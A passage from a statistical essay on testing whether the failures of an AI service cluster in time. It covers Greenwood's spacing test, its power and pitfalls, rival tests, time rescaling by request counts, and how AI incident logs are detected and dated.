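The Bonferroni correction, a standard remedy, divides the 5 percent by the number of tests. With twelve tests, a p-value has to be at most 0.05/12 (about 0.0042) to raise an alarm, which keeps the chance of any false alarm in the year below 5 percent. Holm's method is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest of the twelve p-values with 0.05/12, the next with 0.05/11, and so on, and stops at the first one that is too large. The smallest p-value that m simulations can give is 1/(m + 1), so both methods need at least 239 simulations per test to reach 0.05/12.

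The correction makes real clustering harder to find. For fifty gaps, a single test requires a CV² of 1.44, but each of twelve corrected tests requires more than 1.94. Monthly tests also have little data, only four or five failures each at a rate of one a week, and they split any cluster that crosses the end of a month. If the company can wait, a single test of the whole year avoids both problems. Otherwise, it could use an uncorrected monthly test as a prompt to look at the logs, although nearly half of all years without real clustering will produce at least one alarm.

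## What the test detects and what it misses

The threshold for G limits how often the test raises a false alarm on random records, but it doesn't establish how often the test will detect real clustering. That probability, the test's power, depends on the kind of clustering. In a record of 100 gaps, Greenwood's test almost always detects some kinds and usually misses others that an engineer would notice at a glance.

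### When the failure rate changes

In the simplest departure from a constant-rate Poisson process, failures remain independent but their rate changes during the window. If the rate changes slowly, we can work out the effect on G.

Let the window have length 1, and let f(x) be the rate at time x divided by the average rate. Near time x there are then about k·f(x) gaps per unit of time. If the rate barely changes over a typical gap, these gaps behave like random waits with a mean of 1/(k·f(x)). The square of a random wait averages twice the square of its mean, so each gap contributes about 2/(k²·f(x)²) to G. A short stretch of length dx contributes

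k·f(x) dx × 2/(k²·f(x)²) = (2/k) × dx/f(x).

Adding up the stretches and multiplying by k gives

kG ≈ 2 × (average of 1/f over the window).

The average of 1/f is the arithmetic mean of the rate divided by its harmonic mean, which is 1 divided by the average of 1/rate. So kG is about twice the ratio of the two means, and CV² is kG minus 1. The arithmetic mean is larger than the harmonic mean unless the rate is constant, so any slow change in the rate raises G on average. In *The Asymptotic Power of Certain Tests of Fit Based on Sample Spacings*, Weiss (1957) proved a version of this rule for sums of the gaps raised to any power above 1, and showed that these sums are approximately normally distributed around the predicted value when there are many events.

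If the failure rate doubles from 1 to 2 halfway through the window, its arithmetic mean is 1.5 and its harmonic mean is 1.333, the reciprocal of the average of 1/rate (0.75). The ratio of the two means is 1.125, and doubling it and subtracting 1 gives a CV² of 1.25. The table compares this case with a constant rate and three other changes in the rate. This rule applies to very long records, and the averages for 100 gaps are slightly lower.

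| Failure rate | CV² by the rule | Average CV² for 100 gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Doubles halfway through | 1.25 | 1.22 |
| Grows steadily to five times its first value | 1.41 | 1.33 |
| Ten times higher for a tenth of the window | 2.46 | 2.33 |
| Ten times higher for a hundredth of the window | 1.16 | 1.12 |

The 5 percent threshold for 100 gaps is 1.327. A fault that appears halfway through and doubles the failure rate causes a third of all the failures, yet the test detects it in fewer than a third of records. When the failure rate grows steadily fivefold, the average value of the statistic is almost exactly at the threshold, but fewer than half of the records exceed it because a few with very long gaps raise the average. The test nearly always detects a tenfold rate that lasts for a tenth of the window, because more than half of the failures then fall in that tenth.

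In the last row, 99 failures occur over 100 days, and a tenfold rate on one day produces about nine failures that day. If the failures were spread at random over the 100 days, the chance of any day having nine or more would be below 1 in 10,000. But the average CV² is only 1.12, so Greenwood's test usually doesn't detect the cluster.

This is because G comes mostly from long gaps, as it did with the bunched buses. In a random record, the 37 percent of gaps that are longer than average supply 92 percent of G. Nine failures in one day produce eight very short gaps, which add almost nothing to G. They raise CV² only because the other gaps average about 9 percent longer than the overall mean.

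### Duplicate entries

Some logs contain the same incident more than once. A second entry with the same time adds a gap of zero, which leaves G unchanged but increases k. If every incident appears m times, there are about m times as many gaps, so kG is about 2m instead of 2. CV² is then about 3 when every incident appears twice and about 5 when every incident appears three times.

Duplicate log entries would have made the company's unremarkable quarter look strongly clustered. If the log had listed each of the twelve failures twice, there would be 25 gaps. G would still be 0.128, so CV² would rise from 0.66 to 25 × 0.128 − 1, or about 2.2, which is above the 99th percentile for random records.

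Partial duplication has a smaller effect. If a share s of the entries are duplicates, kG is about 2/(1 − s). In a log of 99 entries, 16 duplicates are enough to raise the average CV² to 1.35, just above the threshold. A company therefore has to merge duplicates before calculating G and decide what counts as one incident before seeing the result.

### A fault that is always present

A fault that is present throughout the window, like the lower reasoning effort in the earlier example, can cause every failure without raising G. Suppose a model handles a million requests a day, and a defect makes each request fail with a probability of one in a million. The number of failures per day averages one and follows the Poisson distribution almost exactly. If users send requests independently and at a steady rate, what happens on one day has no effect on the next, so the failures form a constant-rate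 Poisson process even though they all have the same cause.

Greenwood's test rejects independence for 5 percent of such records, the same rate as when the failures are unrelated. A longer record or a different test of timing wouldn't help, because the failure dates have the same probability distribution in both cases. The company would have to look at other evidence, such as what the failed requests had in common or whether the previous version of the model failed less often.

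This result depends on users encountering the defect independently. If a user retries a failed request several times, and the same defect makes each attempt fail, the log will contain short runs of failures. The test might then detect clustering caused by the retries.

### Many sources in one record

Pooling several services in one log can hide bursts that are obvious in each service alone. If ten services each fail at ten times their usual rate for a tenth of the year, each has a CV² of about 2.46 when tested alone. If these bad periods follow one another without overlapping, then at every moment one service fails at ten times its usual rate and the other nine at their usual rate. The combined rate is constant at 19 times the usual rate of one service, so the pooled CV² is about 1.

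When bad periods start at random times, they sometimes overlap, so the pooled failures still show some clustering. The pooled CV² then averages about 1.43 for ten services and 1.04 for a hundred.

Pooling also supplies more events, which lowers the threshold. If every service contributes 100 gaps, pooling ten services gives 1,000 gaps and lowers the threshold from 1.327 to about 1.11. The test would still find the clustering easily. Pooling a hundred services gives 10,000 gaps and a threshold of about 1.03, which a CV² of 1.04 barely exceeds. As more services join the pool, the excess of CV² over 1 shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to their number, but the threshold's excess over 1 shrinks more slowly, in inverse proportion to the square root of that number.

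Pooling doesn't remove the bursts completely, even with very many sources. According to *Theory of input spike auto- and cross-correlations* (2007), a study of the signals that nerve cells receive, a sum of many independent non-Poisson sequences is in general not Poisson. The correlations within each sequence add up, so N similar sequences have N times the total correlation of one. But the number of unrelated pairs of events grows with N², which makes the related pairs harder to detect. A company that knows which service each failure came from can avoid this problem by testing the services separately and correcting for the number of tests.

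### Failures that nobody reports

Missing reports weaken the signal in a similar way. Suppose failures come in groups of ten at the same moment, and the groups occur at random times. If the record is complete, this is the same as entering every incident ten times, and kG is about 20.

Now let each failure have only a probability p of reaching the record, independently of the others. For N bursts of b failures, the record contains about Nbp reports. A burst leaves at least one report with probability 1 − (1 − p)^b, so the reports fall at about N × [1 − (1 − p)^b] different moments. Those moments are random, so G is about 2 divided by their number. Multiplying by the number of reports gives

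kG ≈ 2bp / [1 − (1 − p)^b].

When failures come in bursts of ten, kG falls from 20 if every failure is recorded to 3.1 if a tenth are and 2.1 if a hundredth are. The corresponding values of CV² are 19, 2.1 and 1.1. With 100 gaps, kG is still above the threshold when a tenth of failures are recorded, but well below it when a hundredth are.

A burst can affect G in this way only if the record contains at least two of its failures. If a tenth of failures are reported, 61 percent of the reports share a burst with at least one other report. If a hundredth are reported, only 9 percent do, and the rest look like isolated events. At that rate, the average CV² would reach the threshold only after well over a thousand reports, from more than 100,000 failures. A record can therefore look random even if every failure in it belonged to a burst.

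### The order of the gaps

Because G ignores the order of the gaps, it can miss a change that is obvious from the dates. If the company's thirteen gaps are rearranged from shortest to longest, the failures come on days 1, 3, 5, 7, 10, 13, 17, 23, 29, 39, 53 and 67. Eight of the twelve fall in the first four weeks, and the other four are spread over the remaining eight weeks. The company might reasonably think it had fixed something. But G is still 0.128, and the test still indicates that the failures are slightly more even than usual.

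The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does detect the change. At every moment, it compares the share of failures so far with the share of the window that has passed, and it uses the largest difference. By day 29, nine of the twelve failures have occurred in about 35 percent of the window. The difference is 0.405, which exceeds the 5 percent threshold of about 0.375 for twelve events.

The order of the gaps can also lead to the opposite error. *A goodness-of-fit test based on a recursive product of spacings* gives two artificial records of fifteen events, chosen as a difficult case. All the events in the first are random, while the second has ten random events and five from a cluster near the middle. The random record leaves the last 38 percent of the window empty, so its G is 0.185, compared with 0.149 for the clustered one. Their CV² values are 1.96 and 1.39, and the 5 percent threshold for sixteen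 gaps is about 1.6, so Greenwood's test would reject independence for the random record and accept it for the clustered one.

Researchers who study bursts in human and natural activity measure the order of gaps separately. *Burstiness and Memory in Complex Systems* defines a memory coefficient, the correlation between each gap and the next. It is positive when short gaps tend to follow short ones and long gaps long ones. The coefficient is 0.09 for the company's actual record and 0.96 for the rearranged one.

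*Limits of memory coefficient in measuring correlated bursts* (2018) points out that the memory coefficient compares only neighbouring gaps. The paper also describes bursty trains, which are runs of events in which no gap exceeds a length the analyst must choose. Counting the events in each train shows whether short gaps occur singly or in long runs.

### How good the test is among its rivals

Weiss (1956), in *A Certain Class of Tests of Fit*, deliberately considered only tests that use the lengths of the gaps and ignore their order, because such tests treat departures in every part of the window roughly alike. He showed that raising the gaps to any power greater than one and adding them up gives a test that will detect a very wide class of departures if there are enough events. He also found that squaring the gaps has some further advantages when the rate changes linearly. Erdmann-Pham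 and colleagues credit Weiss, together with Sethuraman and Rao in 1970, with proving that Greenwood's test is the most powerful against certain linear changes and the most efficient in large samples against a wide class of others.

*Asymptotic properties of goodness of fit tests* (Mirakhmedov, 2025) compares tests that apply the same function to every gap and add the results. Greenwood's test is the most powerful of these for detecting small, smooth changes in the rate in very long records. By Mirakhmedov's formulas, Moran's statistic, which adds up the negative logarithms of the gaps, needs about 2.6 times as many events to detect the same change.

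Moran's statistic sums the logarithms of the gaps, which gives great weight to very short gaps and could help it find bursts. But the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so two entries with the same time make the statistic infinite. This is a serious problem for a log that records only the day of each failure. Like Greenwood's statistic, Moran's doesn't depend on the order of the gaps.

Greenwood's test needs many events to detect a small change in the failure rate, even though it is the best of this group. For a small change, the excess of CV² over 1 is proportional to the square of the change, while the random variation in CV² is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of gaps. A change half as large therefore takes sixteen times as many events to detect. If the rate is 20 percent below average in the first half of the window and 20 percent above it in the second, the average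 CV² reaches the threshold at about 1,700 gaps. If the differences are 10 percent, it reaches the threshold at about 27,000 gaps.

A company that already suspects a particular date can do much better by comparing the number of failures before and after it. If the date is halfway through the window, about 70 failures are enough to detect the 20 percent change and about 270 to detect the 10 percent change, by the same standard. With 99 failures, the comparison detects a doubling of the rate at the halfway point about 96 percent of the time. However, the company has to know the date in advance, and Mirakhmedov notes that tests built for one particular change perform poorly against any other.

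As a compromise between the two, a company could square the time from each failure to the second failure after it, instead of the gap to the next one. Two short gaps in a row then give a short combined gap, so the order of the gaps has some effect. For small, smooth changes in long records, Mirakhmedov's formulas imply that this version needs only about five ninths as many events as the original. Combining more gaps reduces the number further.

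These results are for large samples, but Erdmann-Pham and colleagues tested Greenwood's statistic on records with only ten gaps and compared it with three common alternatives. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest difference between the observed and expected cumulative share of events, and the Cramér–von Mises test averages the squares of these differences over the whole window. Pearson's chi-squared test divides the window into slices and compares the number of events in each with the number expected.

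A simulation study compared Greenwood's test with three others, using 1,000 samples from the random model and from each of two alternatives. The first alternative made the gaps too even, using an Erlang distribution, in which each gap is the sum of several random waits. The second made them too uneven, using a hyperexponential distribution, in which each gap comes at random from one of several distributions with different means. Greenwood's test had high power relative to the other tests against both alternatives, and its advantage was largest when the gaps were too even. The study reports similar results for other numbers of gaps.

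The comparison favours Greenwood's test, though. In both alternatives, each gap is independent of its neighbours and of its position in the window, and the records differ from random ones in having a CV² above or below 1, which is what G measures. The failures don't gather in any particular part of the window, so the Kolmogorov–Smirnov and Cramér–von Mises tests have less to detect. Those two tests have the advantage when the rate doubles halfway through. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov difference is then typically about 0.17 or more, above the threshold of about 0.135 for 99 events.

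Greenwood's statistic isn't always the best sum of powers. Erdmann-Pham and colleagues considered records in which all the gaps are fairly even except one, which may be very long, as when a service fails regularly and then runs without trouble for months. Sums of powers higher than the square can detect this pattern better because they give the longest gap even more weight.

### Tests for short bursts

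Gamma-ray astronomers look for brief flares among random background events, a problem similar to detecting nine failures in one day. In *A fast unbinned test on event clustering in Poisson processes*, Prahl rejected the variance of the gaps because very long gaps affect it too much. His statistic uses only the gaps shorter than the mean. It adds up how far each one falls below the mean, as a fraction of the mean, and divides the sum by the total number of gaps. Equal gaps give zero, and random ones give about 0.37.

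Prahl's formulas allow a direct comparison of his test with Greenwood's for a record of 100 gaps. When the failure rate is ten times higher on one day in 100, Prahl's statistic is typically 1.1 standard deviations above its average for random failures, and Greenwood's is about 0.8 above. When the rate doubles halfway through the record, the figures are about 0.85 for Prahl's and 1.25 for Greenwood's. Prahl's test is somewhat better for the short burst and worse for the lasting change, but neither test reliably detects either pattern in a record this short.

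Prahl also compared his test with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. His test was better at finding several short outbursts, while the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test was better at finding one long active period. In random records of 100 events, the two tests' results had a correlation of only 0.23, so he recommends using both. A company that uses both needs to correct for running two tests.

A scan statistic, which counts the events in the busiest window of a fixed length, is the natural choice for detecting a single short burst. With a one-day window, it would easily find the nine failures. But it loses power if the window is so short that it cuts off part of the burst, or so long that it dilutes the burst with unrelated events.

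*A goodness-of-fit test based on a recursive product of spacings* compares its test with fixed-window counting for detectors that watch for neutrinos from exploding stars. Operators usually count the neutrinos in a window of fixed length and raise an alert if there are too many. The paper's test combines the gaps between neutrinos over many scales, so it doesn't require such a precise choice of window length. It was up to 10 percent less sensitive than counting when the window matched the length of the signal, but up to 20 percent more sensitive when the window suited a different kind of explosion. A company that knows how long its faults usually last should therefore prefer counting failures in a window of that length to Greenwood's test.

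## Correcting for changes in use

A company whose model serves more requests each month should expect more failures each month, even if each request is no riskier than before. By the changing-rate rule, that growth alone raises G. The company already knows about the growth, so it needs a test that corrects for it and detects only the remaining clustering. Time rescaling does this by replacing calendar time with a clock that runs faster when failures are more likely.

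If the company knows the expected rate of failures at every moment, it can replace each failure's date t with Λ(t), the number of failures expected between the start of the window and t. If the failures are independent, the chance that none occurs between dates s and t is e^(−[Λ(t) − Λ(s)]). The new times for s and t are Λ(t) − Λ(s) apart, so the chance that a gap between new times is longer than x is e^(−x), wherever in the window the gap begins. The new times therefore form a Poisson process with a constant rate of 1, and the company can calculate G from them and use the same thresholds as before.

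Now let use grow fivefold in a straight line over the window. At a fraction x of the way through, the rate is proportional to 1 + 4x, and the failures expected so far are proportional to x + 2x². The total at the end is proportional to 3, so the failure moves to the position

(x + 2x²)/3.

At the midpoint of the calendar, the rescaled time is (0.5 + 0.5)/3, or one third. The first quarter of the calendar shrinks to an eighth of the rescaled window, and the last quarter expands to three eighths. For 100 gaps, rescaling lowers the average CV² from 1.33, which is just above the 5 percent threshold, to 0.98, the average for any random record.

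The correction doesn't always matter. If use of our company's model had grown in this way during its twelve weeks, rescaling would have changed G only from 0.128 to 0.127.

The method also works when the rate depends on earlier events. Brown, Barbieri and colleagues (2001), in *The Time-Rescaling Theorem and Its Application to Neural Spike Train Data Analysis*, credit the general theorem to Meyer (1969) and Papangelou (1972), and give an elementary proof for researchers who study how nerve cells fire. A company could build contagion into its expected rate by having each published failure raise the rate for a few days. If the failures still cluster after rescaling, that amount of contagion doesn't explain the clustering. The company still needs a source for the expected rate.

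### Counting requests instead of days

For an AI service, the simplest expected failure rate is proportional to the number of requests. The company numbers its requests in order and records each failure's position in that sequence. If a model receives one million requests on Monday, one million on Tuesday and four million on Wednesday, a failure at midday on Wednesday falls about four million requests into a window of six million, so its position is 0.67, compared with 0.83 by calendar time.

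If every request has the same small chance of failing, independently of the others, the failures form a constant-rate Poisson process on this clock. As before, the company doesn't need to know that chance, only the time of each failure and the number of requests in each hour or day. For self-driving cars, miles driven take the place of the request count.

Measuring time by use is an old idea. In *Testing for a Monotone Trend in a Modulated Renewal Process*, Lewis and Robinson (1973) studied page exceptions, which occur when a program needs data that are not in the computer's main memory. They measured the gaps between exceptions by counting memory references instead of seconds. One sequence had 1,807 exceptions in 8.8 million references. Its gaps had a CV of 3.3, or a CV² of about 11, so the exceptions clustered strongly even after allowing for how heavily the computer was used.

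The choice of what to count can create clustering or hide it. A clock that counts only answered requests stops during an outage, so every failure in the outage falls at the same rescaled time. Counting all requests received avoids this, but users retry failed requests, which speeds up the clock during a fault and spreads out the failures. Counting only the first attempt at each request would be safer.

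Requests also differ in risk. Suppose that in earlier months the model failed once per million chat answers and twenty times per million long programming tasks. Each programming task should then advance the clock twenty times as far as a chat answer. Otherwise the failures in a week with many programming tasks will look like a cluster, even though the model is no more likely to fail at either kind of request.

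Daily totals don't record the time of day, and spreading each day's requests evenly over 24 hours is only an approximation. *Rescaling, thinning or complementing?* (2010) uses the term "naïve" for rescaling binned events this way, by adding up the expected events bin by bin. *Robust Estimation of Self-Exciting Generalized Linear Models with Application to Neuronal Modeling* (2015) reports that the width of the bins can distort the rescaled gaps. To correct for this, it took the gaps expected by chance from a long simulation of the estimated model instead of from theory.

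Measuring gaps in requests instead of days also changes the hypothesis being tested. Suppose a model's use grows linearly to five times its starting level, while its chance of failure per request falls in inverse proportion, to a fifth. Its failures then come at a constant rate per day, so the gaps in days show nothing unusual. Counted in requests, the early failures are closer together than the late ones, and CV² averages about 1.30 in a long record. Both results are correct, because the model became more reliable per request while its daily failure rate stayed the same.

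### When the number of failures is also unusual

Greenwood's test treats the number of failures as fixed. If a company expected 100 failures and had 50, at random times, the test would compare them only with other random records of 50 failures, and the result would look normal. *Detecting Anomalous Event Sequences with Temporal Point Processes* (Shchur, Türkmen and colleagues, 2021) changes the statistic so that it responds to the number of events as well as their spacing.

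They rescale time first. Let V be the number of events expected in the whole window, which is also the window's length on the rescaled clock. Their sum-of-squared-spacings statistic is

ψ = (sum of the squared rescaled gaps)/V.

Each rescaled gap is its share of the window times V, the expected number of events, so the new statistic ψ equals V × G. By comparison, CV² + 1 equals k × G, where k is the number of gaps observed.

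For n random events, G averages 2/(n + 2), so ψ averages 2V/(n + 2). Shchur and colleagues average this over all the values that n could take, and obtain

mean of ψ = 2(V − 1 + e^(−V))/V.

The mean approaches 2 as V grows, and the variance, which is close to 8/V, shrinks towards zero. With V = 100 expected events, the mean is 1.98 and the standard deviation is 0.28. The statistic averages 2.30 for records with 85 events and 1.71 for records with 115, so unusually high and unusually low values are both evidence against the expected rate.

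Because extra failures don't raise ψ, it can miss a burst that Greenwood's original test would detect. Suppose the expected 99 failures occur at random and a fault then adds 50 more at a single moment. Like duplicate entries, the extra failures leave G unchanged, so ψ stays at about 2, but they raise CV² from about 1 to about 2, far above the threshold. (Simply counting the failures would also raise the alarm, since 149 is five standard deviations above 99.)

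Shchur and colleagues compared ψ with three older tests on simulated records with 100 expected events. They tried six departures from a constant-rate Poisson process and increased the strength of each from zero to a maximum. The table describes each departure at half strength.

| Departure | At half strength |
|---|---|
| Lower rate | 25 percent fewer events |
| Stopping | No events in the last 15 percent of the window |
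| Uneven gaps | Independent gaps with a CV² of 2 |
| Self-exciting | Each event directly triggers half an event on average |
| Changing rate | Two cycles between zero and twice the average rate |
| Self-correcting | Each event cuts the rate by 39 percent, and the rate climbs until the next |

They scored each test by its ROC AUC, the probability that the test ranks a randomly chosen abnormal record as more abnormal than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 50 percent, and a perfect test gives 100 percent. ψ was the best or close to it in five of the six cases. It did less well on the self-correcting records, whose events are too evenly spaced.

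Of the older tests, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the event times and the chi-squared test failed to detect a rate that was lower throughout, because they depend only on how the events are distributed over the window. The third, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the lengths of the gaps, failed to detect when the events stopped early, because a long period without events adds only one unusual gap.

### Server logs with known faults

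In the same study, Shchur and colleagues tested ψ on logs from Sock Shop, a small web shop that researchers use for experiments. Its parts run as separate services and communicate over a network. They ran the shop normally for about 14 hours and trained a neural network to predict the rate of each of four types of log entry from earlier entries. They then ran the shop for about five more hours and injected five faults, each for ten minutes.

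They cut the logs into 30-second windows, which gave 1,668 normal windows for training, 502 normal windows for testing and 22 faulty windows per fault. The network's predictions supplied the rescaled clock. These are the average ROC AUC scores from five training runs, in percent:

| Fault | ψ | Kolmogorov–Smirnov, times | Kolmogorov–Smirnov, gaps | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of packets corrupted | 95.5 | 57.4 | 62.1 | 66.6 |
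| 10% of packets corrupted | 99.4 | 59.2 | 97.8 | 59.1 |
| 1% of packets duplicated | 90.9 | 81.1 | 82.8 | 74.6 |
| Packets delayed, front end | 97.6 | 95.6 | 98.9 | 99.3 |
| Packets delayed, all services | 99.6 | 99.8 | 94.7 | 99.8 |

Computers send data over a network in small units called packets. When the fault corrupted only 1 percent of them, ψ separated faulty windows from normal ones far better than the older tests did. The obvious alternative, which uses the probability that the trained network assigns to the whole window, scored 75.9. But ψ had no clear advantage for delays.

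This is the most direct evidence that squared gaps can reveal a fault in a computer service. But each row comes from a single ten-minute injection, and neighbouring windows from one injection are not independent tests. The events were also ordinary log entries, which a busy service produces constantly. A company with one failure a week doesn't have 1,668 normal records to learn from, so it has to rely on its request counts instead.

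### Later tests

*Prompt-augmented Temporal Point Process for Streaming Event Sequence* (2023) later used ψ to show how event data from the shopping site Taobao drifted over time. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues reran the server-log tests in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Event Sequences* (2025) to compare ψ with a new method, CADES. For 1 percent packet corruption, ψ scored 95.0 and CADES 96.5. Across eight server and earthquake datasets, CADES had an average rank of 1.5 among eight methods, compared with 3.6 for ψ.

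CADES also rescales time, then calculates two scores. One measures how far the events are from covering the window evenly, and the other measures how far the gap lengths are from those of a constant-rate Poisson process. It applies the Bonferroni correction because it uses both. The second score addresses a weakness of ψ that Zhang and colleagues point out. If events come at half the expected rate but at perfectly regular intervals, every rescaled gap is 2, so ψ is also 2, the same value as in a long random record.

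A more serious problem with ψ is its false alarms. On the server logs, Zhang and colleagues found that it flagged normal windows much more often than the chosen significance level allowed. The original procedure ranked each new window among the windows used to train the network. A network usually fits its training data better than new data, so new windows can look strange even when nothing is wrong. CADES trains on half of the normal records and ranks new ones among the other half, which kept false alarms within the limit on average.

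None of these methods accounts for a company checking its record every month. *Anytime-valid goodness-of-fit test by e-spacings* (2026) describes a test that remains valid however often the company checks. The test tracks the largest gap between the observations so far and records whether each new observation falls inside it. If the observations are random, the largest gap shrinks faster than under any alternative. A company could apply the test to failures by converting each rescaled gap w to 1 − e^(−w) and entering the results one at a time. Brown and colleagues show that these converted values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Unlike G, this method requires the actual failure rate as well as its pattern over time.

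### How a correction can remove the fault

If a company has no request counts and estimates the expected rate from the failures themselves, it removes much of the clustering the test is meant to detect. For example, if our company sets the expected number of failures in each calendar week equal to the number observed, the four weeks without failures have zero length in the rescaled window, and the bad week grows from a twelfth of the window to a third. G falls from 0.128 to 0.083, just above its minimum of 0.077. Fewer than one in 100,000 random records have failures spaced that evenly.

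The same would happen to a serious fault, such as the earlier example of a tenfold failure rate for a tenth of the window. If the company divides the window into ten parts and estimates the rate in each from its failures, the bad part expands to about half of the rescaled window. The average CV² then falls from 2.33 to about 1 or a little less. If the rate model is flexible enough to follow every burst, the fault becomes part of the expected rate and the test can't detect it.

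A less flexible model absorbs less clustering, but even a simple trend can absorb some. Lewis and Robinson divided 2,771 earthquakes in California and Nevada into six successive sections and applied the standard test for a trend to each. All six had a significant trend, three upwards and three downwards, although the record as a whole had none. They saw no particular reason to expect a trend. Earthquakes cluster, and a cluster near one end of a section looks like a rising or falling rate. Rescaling a section by its apparent trend would therefore have removed part of the clustering.

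Deciding where to stop correcting is hard. Lewis (1971), in *Recent Results in the Statistical Analysis of Univariate Point Processes*, analysed arrivals at an English intensive care unit. He expected them to be regular if they all came from surgical operations and clustered if they all came from the emergency room. Four successive 409-day periods had 251, 350, 372 and 316 arrivals, so the rate had clearly changed. After he rescaled the first period by a simple trend, no test showed a significant departure from a constant-rate Poisson process.

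A trend and a daily cycle were not enough to model the rate for the complete record of 1,458 arrivals. Adding a curve to the trend revealed another possible cycle of about a year and a half. Lewis could have added that too, but the dates alone can't establish whether such a cycle belongs in the expected rate or is the clustering that the test should detect. He considered the general problem of smoothing events into a rate unsolved.

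### Keeping the rate separate from the failures

The company should estimate the expected failure rate from how much the system is used, or from an earlier period, and never from the failures being tested. It should also choose the rate model before seeing the result. If it tries several models and keeps one because it removes or preserves the cluster, the p-value means little.

When the company fits a model to the events under test, the fitted values suit those events better than the true values would. This makes the record look too consistent with the model, even if the model is correct and has few parameters. Baars, Can and Laeven (2025), in *Asymptotically distribution-free goodness-of-fit testing for point processes*, simulated 500 records from a self-exciting model and fitted the same type of model to each. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test at the 5 percent level that ignored the fitting rejected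 one record, when it should have rejected about 25. The test also had less power to detect wrong models.

Baars and colleagues remove the effect of the fitting mathematically. On 191 cases of Rocky Mountain spotted fever in Florida, their corrected tests rejected an epidemic model (p-values from 0.01 to 0.05), but the usual tests on rescaled gaps did not (0.08 to 0.48). Baars and colleagues' method assumes that the rate has no long-term trend, so it doesn't cover a service whose use is growing. *Goodness-of-Fit Testing for Point Processes in Large Populations* (Can, Khmaladze and Laeven, 2026) develops a related correction that covers models of software reliability and applies it to real software failures.

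Estimating the rate from separate data causes the opposite error. *Hawkes Processes with Variable Length Memory* (2025), which draws on work by Reynaud-Bouret and colleagues, warns that this tends to make p-values too small. Suppose the true rate is constant, but a company estimates it separately for ten parts of the quarter, using 99 failures from the quarter before. Each part has about ten failures, so the estimates are typically off by about 30 percent. When the company uses these estimates to rescale the new quarter, the average CV² is about 1.18 instead of 1, even though the failures don't cluster. Rescaling by request counts in the millions adds almost no sampling error of this kind.

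Simulation can allow for the error if it repeats the estimation as well as the test:

1. Estimate the rate from the earlier period, rescale the new failures and calculate G.
2. Use the estimated rate to simulate both an earlier period and a new one, with the same numbers of failures as the real periods.
3. Estimate the rate again from the simulated earlier period.
4. Rescale the simulated new failures by that second estimate and calculate their G.
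5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, and rank the real G among the simulated values.

If the company has no data from an earlier period, it can fit a model with very few parameters to the failures under test and refit it in every simulation. Refitting brings the false-alarm rate close to its intended level, but the test still can't detect clustering that the model has already fitted.

Failures from an earlier period can also reflect the fault that the test is meant to detect. If a scheduled update has broken the service every Monday for a year, last quarter's failures will make a high Monday failure rate look normal. Rescaling will then stretch the Mondays in the new quarter and spread out their failures. Rescaling by request counts avoids this problem, because the Monday failures stay clustered unless requests are also concentrated on Mondays.

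## Failure logs of AI services

In the Sock Shop experiment, the researchers injected the faults, so they knew when each one began. A company that runs a real service has only a list of tickets, the records that its staff or software open when something goes wrong. The large AI companies publish many of these tickets on a status page. Before a fault gets a published date, the company has to detect it, open a ticket, decide whether that ticket belongs with others, and give it a time. Each step can change the gaps between the recorded failures.

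### From a fault to a ticket

Chu and colleagues traced a ChatGPT outage on 10 April 2024. User complaints began to rise at around 17:30. OpenAI started investigating at 17:56, identified the problem at 20:39, began monitoring a fix at 20:49 and declared the outage over at 20:56. Chu and colleagues measure the time between failures from the start of one investigation to the start of the next, so they record this outage as starting about 26 minutes after complaints began to rise.

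If every outage entered the log 26 minutes late, the gaps between outages would stay the same. If the delays vary independently, random failures still look random in the log, although a burst shorter than the delays spreads out. Delays do more harm when they put several failures into the log together. For example, if customers report three unrelated faults over a weekend to a company that reads its messages on Monday, the test may detect a cluster that comes only from the company's working hours.

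Automated monitors reduce these delays, but they also determine what counts as a failure. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor at Microsoft that raises an alarm if more than 4 percent of calls fail within an hour. It would miss a fault that makes 3 percent of calls fail, and it might open several tickets for a single fault whose failure rate hovers around 4 percent. If engineers lowered the threshold halfway through the year, the log would fill faster in the second half even if the service were just as reliable as before.

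People rather than monitors reported 38.3 percent of the incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services, compared with 13.7 percent in its other cloud services. The AI incidents date from June 2020 to February 2024. Chen and colleagues point out that nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and that many of the monitors were adapted from those for other kinds of service. False alarms made up 11.0 percent of the incidents that monitors detected in the AI services, compared with 3.8 percent in the others. False alarms at random times make a real burst harder to detect, and a single oversensitive monitor can create a spurious one.

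*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) covers 156 severe incidents in a Microsoft service that runs AI models. Monitors detected 74 percent of them. The study includes only severe incidents from April to June 2025, so this figure doesn't prove that monitoring had improved.

### Outages and wrong answers

Monitors can count outages because a failed request produces an error code or no reply. A wrong or harmful answer usually arrives the same way as a good one, so it enters the log only if something checks the content or a user complains. In 74 percent of the 156 severe incidents, the service returned the standard code for an internal server error. Only about five consisted of invalid outputs.

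Chen and colleagues found that invalid output was the main symptom in a larger share, 14.5 percent, of the severe AI incidents they analysed in depth. Most of these incidents involved poor answers. In the rest, a content filter malfunctioned and either let harmful material through or blocked legitimate requests. Users often reported such incidents, and nobody knows how many others went unreported.

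Even when a company catches a fault of this kind, the logged date can be misleading. From 16:10 UTC on 22 April 2026 to 01:59 the next morning, a fault at Anthropic lowered the quality of some structured outputs, which are answers in a fixed format that other programs can read. *Incident History* (2026), a third-party copy of Anthropic's log, shows the ticket opening at 21:25 on 23 April, 29 hours after the fault began and 19 hours after it ended. Two other tickets opened in the meantime, so the log lists the three failures in the wrong order.

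A service log records outages reasonably well but wrong answers poorly. A company that wants to test the timing of wrong answers could check a fixed share of all answers, chosen at random, and record when each wrong one was produced. It would still miss most wrong answers, but which ones it missed would no longer depend on who complained.

### Splitting, merging and dating tickets

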